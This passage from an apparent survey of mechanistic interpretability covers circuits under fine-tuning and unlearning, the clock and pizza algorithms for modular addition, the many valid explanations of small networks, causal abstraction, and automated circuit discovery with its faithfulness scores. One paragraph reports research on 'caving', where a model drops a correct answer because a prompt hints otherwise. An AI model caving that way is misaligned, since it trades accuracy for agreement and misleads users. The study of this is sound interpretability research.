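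Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, offers a way to separate these explanations. Cut the base model B and its fine-tuned descendant D at the same layer, and run all four combinations of early layers U and late layers L. If Y is the logit of the descendant's preferred token minus that of the base model's, the interaction is

C = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

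The first bracket gives the effect of the new late layers after the new early layers, and the second gives their effect after the old early layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the two effects on mathematical prompts were 3.28 and 3.43 logits, so the late layers' improvement hardly depended on the changes to the early layers. In instruction-tuned models from five families, the two effects averaged 2.44 and 0.76, so most of the late layers' effect depended on the earlier changes. Zhou swapped whole stacks of layers, but one could make the same comparison with Goat's value fetchers by giving them Llama's position signal.

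### Training a behaviour away

Fine-tuning improved entity tracking in Goat, but in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) used it to make GPT-2 small worse at the name task, by training the model on sentences with wrong endings.

In one training set, each sentence ended with the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Five passes through this data lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now raised the subject's logit and lowered the indirect object's. The negative name movers also reversed, and ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. In another set, each sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared earlier in it. After training on this set, the name movers stopped copying the indirect object, and the S-inhibition heads directed the name movers' attention away from both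 names. Further training on correct sentences restored the heads' original roles.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to Craver's literal condition, and the name movers and S-inhibition heads meet it. But the first set installed the opposite behaviour more than it removed the original one. The opposite behaviour also requires the model to find the repeated name, so it isn't surprising that the same heads took part. The second set is the better test. In both cases, the researchers mainly recorded what heads attended to and wrote in the running model, which depends on earlier layers as well as on the heads' own weights.

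Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct sentences, which raised the logit difference to 26.83 after 100 passes. The negative name movers grew stronger along with the name movers, even though they push the output away from the correct answer. So a part can change along with a behaviour without helping to produce it.

### Parts that change while the behaviour stays

A circuit's parts can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the original training of the Pythia models, using copies saved at many points over 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and performance on the name task held up.

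The algorithm was more stable than the heads. At each saved copy, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step of the name circuit, such as the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically.

Fine-tuning can cause similar turnover. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that circuits moved to different components even on tasks the model already performed perfectly, and that attention heads shifted much more than feed-forward layers. A top-down test therefore needs a baseline. If a head changes while researchers train a behaviour away, that is weak evidence that the head contributes to the behaviour unless it changes less when they train the model for as long on something that doesn't affect the behaviour.

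### Separating the explanations

Suppose that researchers train a behaviour away and then examine a head from the proposed circuit. Whether or not the head has changed, there are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different control:

| The head | Possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Has not changed | It was idle all along | Patch it between matched prompts in the original model; an idle head has no effect |
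| Has not changed | It still does its job, but the model bypasses it | Copy its output from the retrained model into the original on the same prompt; the original still answers correctly |
| Has not changed | Training preserved it for another task | Patch it between matched prompts for that task in the retrained model |
| Has changed | Its change helped to remove the behaviour | Swap only this head between the two models, in both directions; the behaviour moves with it |
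| Has changed | It changed for an unrelated reason | Train equally long on data that leave the behaviour alone; it changes about as much |

An idle head would also give a positive result on the second control, so that control is informative only for a head that passes the first.

Bypassing seems to be common. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) found that, in small synthetic settings, fine-tuning usually puts a "wrapper" over an ability instead of removing it. A few steps of further training on a task that needed the ability restored it.

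Research on unlearning (training a model to forget particular data) has produced a more exact test. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a reference model that never saw the data. They copy the reference model's residual stream into the original at one layer and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's stream. If the log-probability falls by 2 with the reference model's stream and by 0.5 with the unlearned model's, the unlearning has erased a quarter of what that layer carried.

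The test needs a reference model. *TULIP* (2026) points out that if the receiving model already knows a fact, its later layers may supply the answer whatever the patch contains. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude layers where even patching in the reference model's stream does no damage. They checked the scale on models trained without 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the data to be forgotten. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

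The best-controlled study of parts that do change is *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). It examines "caving", in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". A few attention heads carry most of the hint's influence. The researchers copied these heads' query and output weights from base models into their fine-tuned versions, and caving barely changed. To check that copying weights can affect caving, they also copied a fine-tuned model's early layers into its base model, and caving rose.

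They then compared a model before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made it more responsive to hints. Swapping only the attention patterns in six middle layers moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level of responsiveness. This held in two model families. Random sets of six layers moved the behaviour by less than 30 per cent, but only after the researchers excluded the layer containing the main head that passes the hint on. Earlier random sets that included that layer had moved it by as much as 74 per cent in one family, so some of the difference between the versions also passes through that layer.

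The six layers lie just below the heads that read the hint. Training can therefore change a behaviour by changing the inputs to its constituents, even when their own weights contribute little to the change. A researcher who looked only for altered weights in those heads might wrongly conclude that the heads aren't part of the mechanism.

### One mechanism or two?

A bicycle illustrates the same point. When its rear wheel is on a stand, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle, but the chain runs exactly as before. The chain was still part of the mechanism. An unchanged part fails the top-down condition if that condition is read literally, but Craver's rule counts a part as irrelevant only if it also fails the bottom-up condition.

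The opposite result can also mislead. If a model gives different outputs to the same prompts after training, something inside it must have changed, so finding that *some* part changed is no evidence that the circuit explains the behaviour. Training is also far from an ideal intervention, because it adjusts many weights at once and can affect a head through paths unrelated to the behaviour. This is the fat-handedness that Baumgartner and Gebharter described.

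Strictly speaking, retraining replaces the original phenomenon rather than intervening on it. If the phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs, a model that has lost the relation no longer has a mechanism for it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar objection to restoring forgotten knowledge by further fine-tuning, which effectively produces a new model. The study instead tries to recover the knowledge from the same model by emphasising key words in the prompt.

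A retrained model is therefore informative about the original only to the extent that they still share mechanisms, and similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that they share many. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses, one to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. The late layers depended much more on the new early layers in the models trained on codes than in those trained on instructions, by 5.56 logits in one model family and 4.18 in another. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compared unlearned models with one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. For all but one unlearning method, performance on that data didn't change smoothly along a straight line between the two models' weights, which the paper interprets as a sign of different mechanisms.

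The same groups of heads do the same jobs in Llama-7B and Goat, and Llama can use Goat's activations directly. So it is reasonable to call this a single mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened, at least at the level of those groups.

In Pythia-160m, the explanation "head 4.6 copies the name" stopped being true about a tenth of the way through training. The explanation "name movers copy the name that the S-inhibition heads leave available", which identifies heads by their function, remained true to the end.

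## Modular addition and the problem of several correct explanations

An explanation can stay true while a network's parts change, as in Pythia-160m. Several explanations can also fit the same unchanged network. This second problem is hard to study in a language model because nobody can list all the candidate explanations. In a network with a few hundred neurons, or with fewer than ten, researchers can inspect every weight and sometimes try every possible circuit.

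### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The transformer eventually gave the right answer to nearly all the rest too.

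They found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a as the point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and does the same thing with each:

1. Look up the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
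3. Add a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit of each possible answer c.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency.

In the sum 50 + 80, frequency 14 places 50 at 22/113 of the way round the circle, because 14 × 50 = 700 leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. It places 80 at 103/113. Adding these gives 125/113 of a turn, which ends at 12/113, where 17 lies. The answer 17 therefore scores 1, but 9 lies next to it, at 13/113, and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two because they arrange the numbers in a different order. At frequency 35, for example, 9 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 9 would score 1.40.

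### The evidence for the circles

Some of the evidence comes from the weights. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors contains only six frequencies of appreciable strength, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity along these directions.

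Ablations support the same account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the neurons' activity along the ten directions, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by half. When they removed those directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability. Removing any of the five main frequencies from the logits made the network perform worse, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This last experiment edits the finished output, so it shows which frequencies make up the output but not which internal parts produced them.

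The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Few circuit studies go this far in replacing a network's parts with the researchers' description of them.

Training curves provide a different kind of evidence. The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on new ones until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. This pattern is known as grokking. The researchers also measured the training loss with the five frequencies removed. It rose between passes 1,400 and 9,400 while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was coming to depend on the circles before its answers to new sums improved. Those answers improved as training removed the memorised ones.

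### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock. They also described a second algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They found it in networks that add modulo 59 and whose attention heads always give every position the same weight.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. The midpoint of the straight line between them is at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or one o'clock, the correct answer to 10 + 3. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the clock face into slices, hence the name "pizza".

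The two algorithms produce different logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza's signal depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The factor is 0.97 for 12 and 1, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is 0 for 10 and 4, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The same is true of 9 and 3, so the algorithm can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

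Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the algorithms. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's logit depends entirely on the distance between the inputs, a typical constant-attention network scored 0.17 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. The pizza algorithm also treats its inputs symmetrically, so a small change to either number's vector should affect a logit in the same way. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the first network and 33 per cent similar in the second. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits computed from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

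When the researchers varied how much ordinary attention a network had, they found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock. But only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, such as 17 and its neighbours on the circle, and the right answer is the candidate that all the sets share. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,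 and their trained networks fit this prediction well.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposedly a clock and the other a pizza. In both, the signals entering the neurons for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, as expected if the network averages the points. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same results whether their attention was constant or ordinary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not occur naturally.

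According to the earlier argument, clocks and pizzas may be different mechanisms that carry out the same abstract procedure, but the later argument implies that the supposed clocks were never a separate mechanism. Even then, much of Nanda and colleagues' account can be correct. They found the cosine of w(a + b) in the neurons' output, while the disc appears in the neurons' input, so a network could average the points first and its neurons could then compute the cosine. But it becomes doubtful that attention does the multiplying. A shared disc also doesn't by itself explain why the two kinds of network scored so differently on Zhong and colleagues' measures.

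Large models may add in another way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours instead of a separate circle for each.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers could measure the differences between clock and pizza. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations would pass all the usual tests. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways.

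They started from circuits, testing every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off and treating activity above it as 1 and below it as 0. An interpretation passed if every gate's output followed correctly from the gates feeding it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

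Starting from algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as a formula's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

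Some of these explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same value on all four possible inputs. They differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs.

Other disagreements are about normal runs. With one cut-off, a neuron in this circuit counts as 1 unless both inputs are on, while with another it counts as 1 only if both are off. Even these readings are compatible if the neuron's activity reflects how many inputs are on, because each cut-off keeps part of that information.

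### Testing what the parts do

The circuit-first search tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, and whether a description fits the parts' recorded activity. To test a description of what the parts *do*, researchers can intervene in the same way on the network and on the proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

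An invented XOR network with two neurons, s and t, illustrates the method. For inputs A and B,

s = A + B

t = the larger of 0 and A + B − 1

output = s − 2t

The network answers 1 if the output is above 0.5.

| Inputs | s | t | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher proposes that s stands for "A or B", t stands for "A and B", and the last step answers 1 if s is true and t is false. Another agrees about s and t but thinks the last step answers 1 if s and t differ. Both descriptions give the correct output for every input.

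An *interchange intervention* can distinguish them. Suppose we run the network with both inputs on, but give s the value it has when both are off. The output is 0 − 2 = −2, so the network answers 0. If we make the same change in the two algorithms, "A or B" is false while "A and B" is true. The first algorithm also answers 0, but the second answers 1. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. Unlike a faithfulness score, this measure would fall if someone swapped the descriptions of s and t.

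But the intervention creates a combination that never occurs in normal runs, so it violates the stricter form of the matching condition described earlier. If we want to explain how the undamaged network computes XOR, the two descriptions are equally good. The first is better only if the explanation should also cover how the network responds to interventions.

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an experimenter tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this won't affect the behaviour. If s means only "at least one input is on", its values of 1 and 2 should be interchangeable. In the invented network, swapping them never changes the answer, but it always changes the output by 1. The hypothesis therefore passes if the phenomenon to be explained is the answer and fails if it is the exact output.

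Both methods mainly compare final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that an algorithm could match these outputs while misdescribing the steps in between. They require the algorithm to predict the network's internal state after each step, both when that step starts from the network's own previous state and when the algorithm runs from the beginning, so that its errors can build up. They also require the network to give the same answers when steps of the algorithm replace its layers.

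The account of addition modulo 113 passed these tests with no mismatches in the test data, partly because Palumbo and colleagues treated two internal states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead compared the middle step's values, rounded to one decimal place, the error rate was 100 per cent. The formulas describe what that step contributes to the answer but not its exact activity.

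Different tests can also favour different explanations. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and wrote two descriptions of the 34 neurons that matter most. The more detailed one mispredicted the neurons' state for about 18 per cent of formulas, and the simpler one for 31 per cent. But when each description replaced the network's layers, the simpler one changed 0.3 per cent of the answers and the more detailed one 1.3 per cent.

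### When any algorithm fits

Each step of the algorithm corresponds to one neuron in the invented network, but researchers usually have to search for the correspondence in real networks. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for directions in activation space, which assumes that the network encodes information linearly. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without it.

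They proved that if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof needs a few conditions that are plausible for large networks, most importantly that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. If an activation identifies the whole input, a complicated enough function can read any intermediate value off it. The function can also turn each interchange into an activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts.

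Sutter and colleagues found such correspondences in practice. On the name task, they used non-linear functions to match an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the search. When they restricted the search to linear functions, only a fully trained model matched the algorithm almost perfectly.

The theorem shows that a perfect correspondence exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On a simpler task, one algorithm never matched the network much better than chance, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their function. Still, a high score means little unless the same search fails on an untrained network.

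Sutter and colleagues think that causal abstraction needs an added assumption about how networks encode information. The matching condition could also exclude many of these correspondences, though they don't discuss it. The theorem requires only that some activation gives the right output, even if the network never produces that activation. A researcher could therefore reject any correspondence that works only by inserting activations unlike those in normal runs.

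### When are two interpretations the same?

The number of explanations also depends on what counts as a different explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from a sample, without having to state the interpretations.

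Their method starts with two networks and makes variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. The score is 1 if each network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

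The researchers tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity. On the name task, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

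This is a useful way to ask whether clock and pizza networks share an interpretation. But researchers must know which parts lie outside the circuit before they can make variants. If 85 circuits each suffice, a part can be outside one and inside another. Sun and Toneva also measure only linear similarity, so their results depend on the kind of assumption that Sutter and colleagues discuss.

### Choosing between circuits that all work

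None of these papers applies Craver and colleagues' idea of causal betweenness, which could considerably reduce the number of competing circuits. Méloux and colleagues removed the rest of the network before testing a circuit, so they learned which sets of parts can compute XOR on their own. But a part lies causally between input and output only if it contributes while the whole network is running.

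Suppose that the invented XOR network also has copies of its two neurons, s′ and t′, and that its output is s − 2t + s′ − 2t′. Seven sets of neurons give the right answers by themselves: the six that combine exactly one of s and s′ with t, t′ or both, and the full set of four. In the intact network, all four neurons respond to the inputs, and replacing any one neuron's activation with its value on another input can change the answer, so all four are constituents of the mechanism. Each of the six smaller sets is a part of this mechanism that could give the right answers without the rest.

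Now suppose that nothing uses the output of s′ and t′. Four sets still work alone, because adding idle neurons to s and t has no effect. Only s and t lie between input and output, so betweenness selects the smallest set here. It selects the largest in the first network, where choosing the sparsest circuit would be wrong. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and in their experiments it didn't single one out.

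Betweenness has limits. Testing parts one at a time can miss redundant ones, as with the twin heads. The result also depends on what counts as a part, and the same addition network can be described as 512 neurons or as five frequencies. Even when betweenness shows that a part contributes, it doesn't determine whether to describe that part as "at least one input is on" or "the number of inputs that are on".

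Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable if each helps predict and control the network. They also point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Craver's norm of completeness is stricter, because it requires all and only the relevant parts, but it still allows more than one description. The pizza algorithm and the comparison with remainders can both be true of one network, since the first describes the steps and the second describes what they achieve. Clock and pizza can't both be complete explanations of the same circle, because they differ on whether the distance between the two numbers affects the logits. So once researchers have fixed the phenomenon,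 the contrast and the units, only the account of the network's parts and their effects has to be unique.

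## Automated circuit discovery and its scores

A researcher can test every possible circuit in a network of six neurons, but not in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections between its components. For models of that size, an algorithm can search for circuits, guided by a score such as faithfulness. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it, choosing the units, and patching repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. They automated only the third step. The result depends on the score, so it matters whether a circuit with a high score is a mechanism.

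### Cutting one connection at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole computational graph and works back from the output. For each connection it does the following:

1. Replace what the connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier cuts in place.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced network.
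3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, make the cut permanent. Otherwise, restore the connection.

Suppose that an invented model can answer only "Rome" or "Paris", and that three heads write to its output. On the Colosseum prompt, a city head contributes 4 to the logit difference, a helper head 0.5 and a suppressor head −0.5, which makes 4 in total. On the Louvre prompt every sign is reversed, so cutting a connection flips the sign of its contribution. With a threshold of 0.01, a search that starts with the suppressor goes like this:

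| Connection tested | Logit difference if cut | Divergence if cut | Change in divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor head | 5 | 0.0066 | +0.0066 | Cut |
| Helper head | 4 | 0 | −0.0066 | Cut |
| City head | −4 | 3.86 | +3.86 | Keep |

The resulting circuit is the city head alone, and it scores perfectly because the effects of omitting the helper and the suppressor cancel. If the search starts with the helper head, cutting that head lowers the logit difference to 3 and raises the divergence by 0.0125, so the search keeps it and then cuts the suppressor. The order of testing can therefore change the circuit even when no head is a backup for another. Neither circuit contains the suppressor, because the model is already nearly certain of "Rome" and cutting the suppressor, which pushes it further towards that answer, barely changes the probabilities.

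Both problems occur in practice. Conmy and colleagues report one task on which the order of testing affected the result. On the name task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and found them only at very small thresholds when it used the KL divergence. It did much better on the task of choosing a later year, where it kept 68 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

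### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC has to run the model once for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the measure changes when an activation changes slightly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of a connection from u to v as

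score = (clean activation of u − corrupted activation of u) · (gradient at v's input)

If a connection carries 2 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on the Louvre prompt, and the gradient is 1.5, the estimated effect of patching it is (2 − (−1)) × 1.5 = 4.5. The researcher keeps the connections with the largest scores in absolute value.

The estimate fails when the effect isn't proportional to the change. Suppose a connection carries 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the next component outputs whatever value it receives, up to a maximum of 2. Patching lowers that component's output from 2 to −1, a change of 3. But at the clean value, small changes to the input leave the output at 2, so the gradient and the connection's EAP score are both 0.

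EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over a series of points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If the connection's value rises steadily from −1 to 3, the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the way and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the change in value by the average gradient gives 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is correct.

However, values don't always rise steadily. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose multiplying each gradient by the change at that stage, a quantity called conductance. Suppose a value stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1.5, and climbs to 4 in the second half, where the gradient is 0.5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving 4 × 1 = 4, while conductance gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. They prove that where several branches add up, conductance always ranks them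 by how much patching each would change the result, and that EAP-IG can get this order wrong.

### Which conditions the algorithms test

Neither algorithm was designed around the philosophers' criteria, but each tests some of the conditions automatically:

| Condition | ACDC | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Tested, but in a network that earlier cuts have already altered | Estimated for the intact network |
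| Stimulation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Top-down (2021) | Implied, because a patch has no effect if the activation is the same on both prompts | Implied, because the first factor in the score is then 0 |
| Matching | Met by the inserted values if they come from a real prompt, but not by their surroundings | Not tested, because the method extrapolates from tiny changes |
| Stable context | Not tested when the search averages over types of prompt | Not tested when the search averages over types of prompt |
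| Coupling and No De-Coupling | No search for new prompts that bypass the circuit | No search for new prompts that bypass the circuit |
| Top-down, read literally (2007) | Not tested | Not tested |

Both algorithms therefore exclude standing conditions by construction, as long as the replacement values come from matched prompts. They can also exclude a constituent that has a substitute, as with the OR gates described earlier. Since they return only a set of connections, a researcher still has to work out what each part does.

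### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into a faithfulness experiment, including the size of the units, the replacement values and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven published studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 per cent after ablating whole heads with average values. But their circuit specifies connections at particular words, so the best-fitting test ablates all connections outside the circuit, taking word position into account. The median score on that test is well over 100 per cent, which means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when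 Miller and colleagues ablated at every word. When they ablated whole heads, scores also fell if they used values from another prompt instead of averages.

Averaging the logit differences and then taking a percentage gives a lower score than averaging the percentages for each prompt. On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were higher when the sentence introduced the subject first, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the model uses different signals for the two orders.

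Those extreme values are less alarming than they look. Wu and colleagues traced similar outliers to the step that divides the circuit's change in output by the model's. If switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the model's output by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100 per cent although the two outputs are only 0.2 apart. In their data, the worst scores came on prompts where the switch barely changed the model's output, yet the undivided difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This doesn't explain why the median changes when the ablation does.

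### Strict tests on six published circuits

A score of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit does better than the full model about as often as it does worse (between 40 and 60 per cent of the time).
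- **Independence:** once the experimenter ablates the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt has no statistical relation to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit does more damage than removing a useless one. To find out how much damage that is, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

Shi and colleagues ran the tests on two circuits that a compiler had written into small transformers and on four that researchers had found in trained ones. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and the later-year circuit, the only two from GPT-2 small, failed every test. Removing about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections,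 or about half of the later-year circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

Failures on these three tests are more informative than passes, because a circuit passes each test unless the data provide evidence against it, and the study didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a real failure.

The two GPT-2 circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing nine tenths of the model's connections. But when the replacement values came from matched prompts, ablating the name circuit changed the model's performance more than ablating the entire model did. Shi and colleagues suspect that the dataset is responsible. Spoofing, the insertion of false information, may also contribute, because signals from two prompts mix only when the model is partly corrupted. Whatever the cause, the damage from ablating a circuit doesn't measure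 how much of the mechanism it contains.

### Circuits that researchers built in

A network with a known mechanism ought to provide a better standard. Tracr makes such networks by compiling short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered this program's circuit perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when they used activations from other inputs.

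Miller and colleagues traced the discrepancy to one connection, which the network uses only for each character's position in the text. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection is a standing condition, like the constant head, and matters only under zero ablation. They then counted a connection as correct only if it matters when activations are replaced with those from other inputs. By that standard, ACDC and two other search methods all recovered the circuit perfectly. So even someone who knows the program must decide whether standing conditions count before they can say whether the connection belongs to the circuit.

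Another benchmark, InterpBench, provides small transformers that have more varied built-in circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ambiguity in it. The diagram of one circuit corresponds to 30 connections, but InterpBench defines its circuits by components, which keep all their outputs, so reproducing that circuit exactly took 587 connections.

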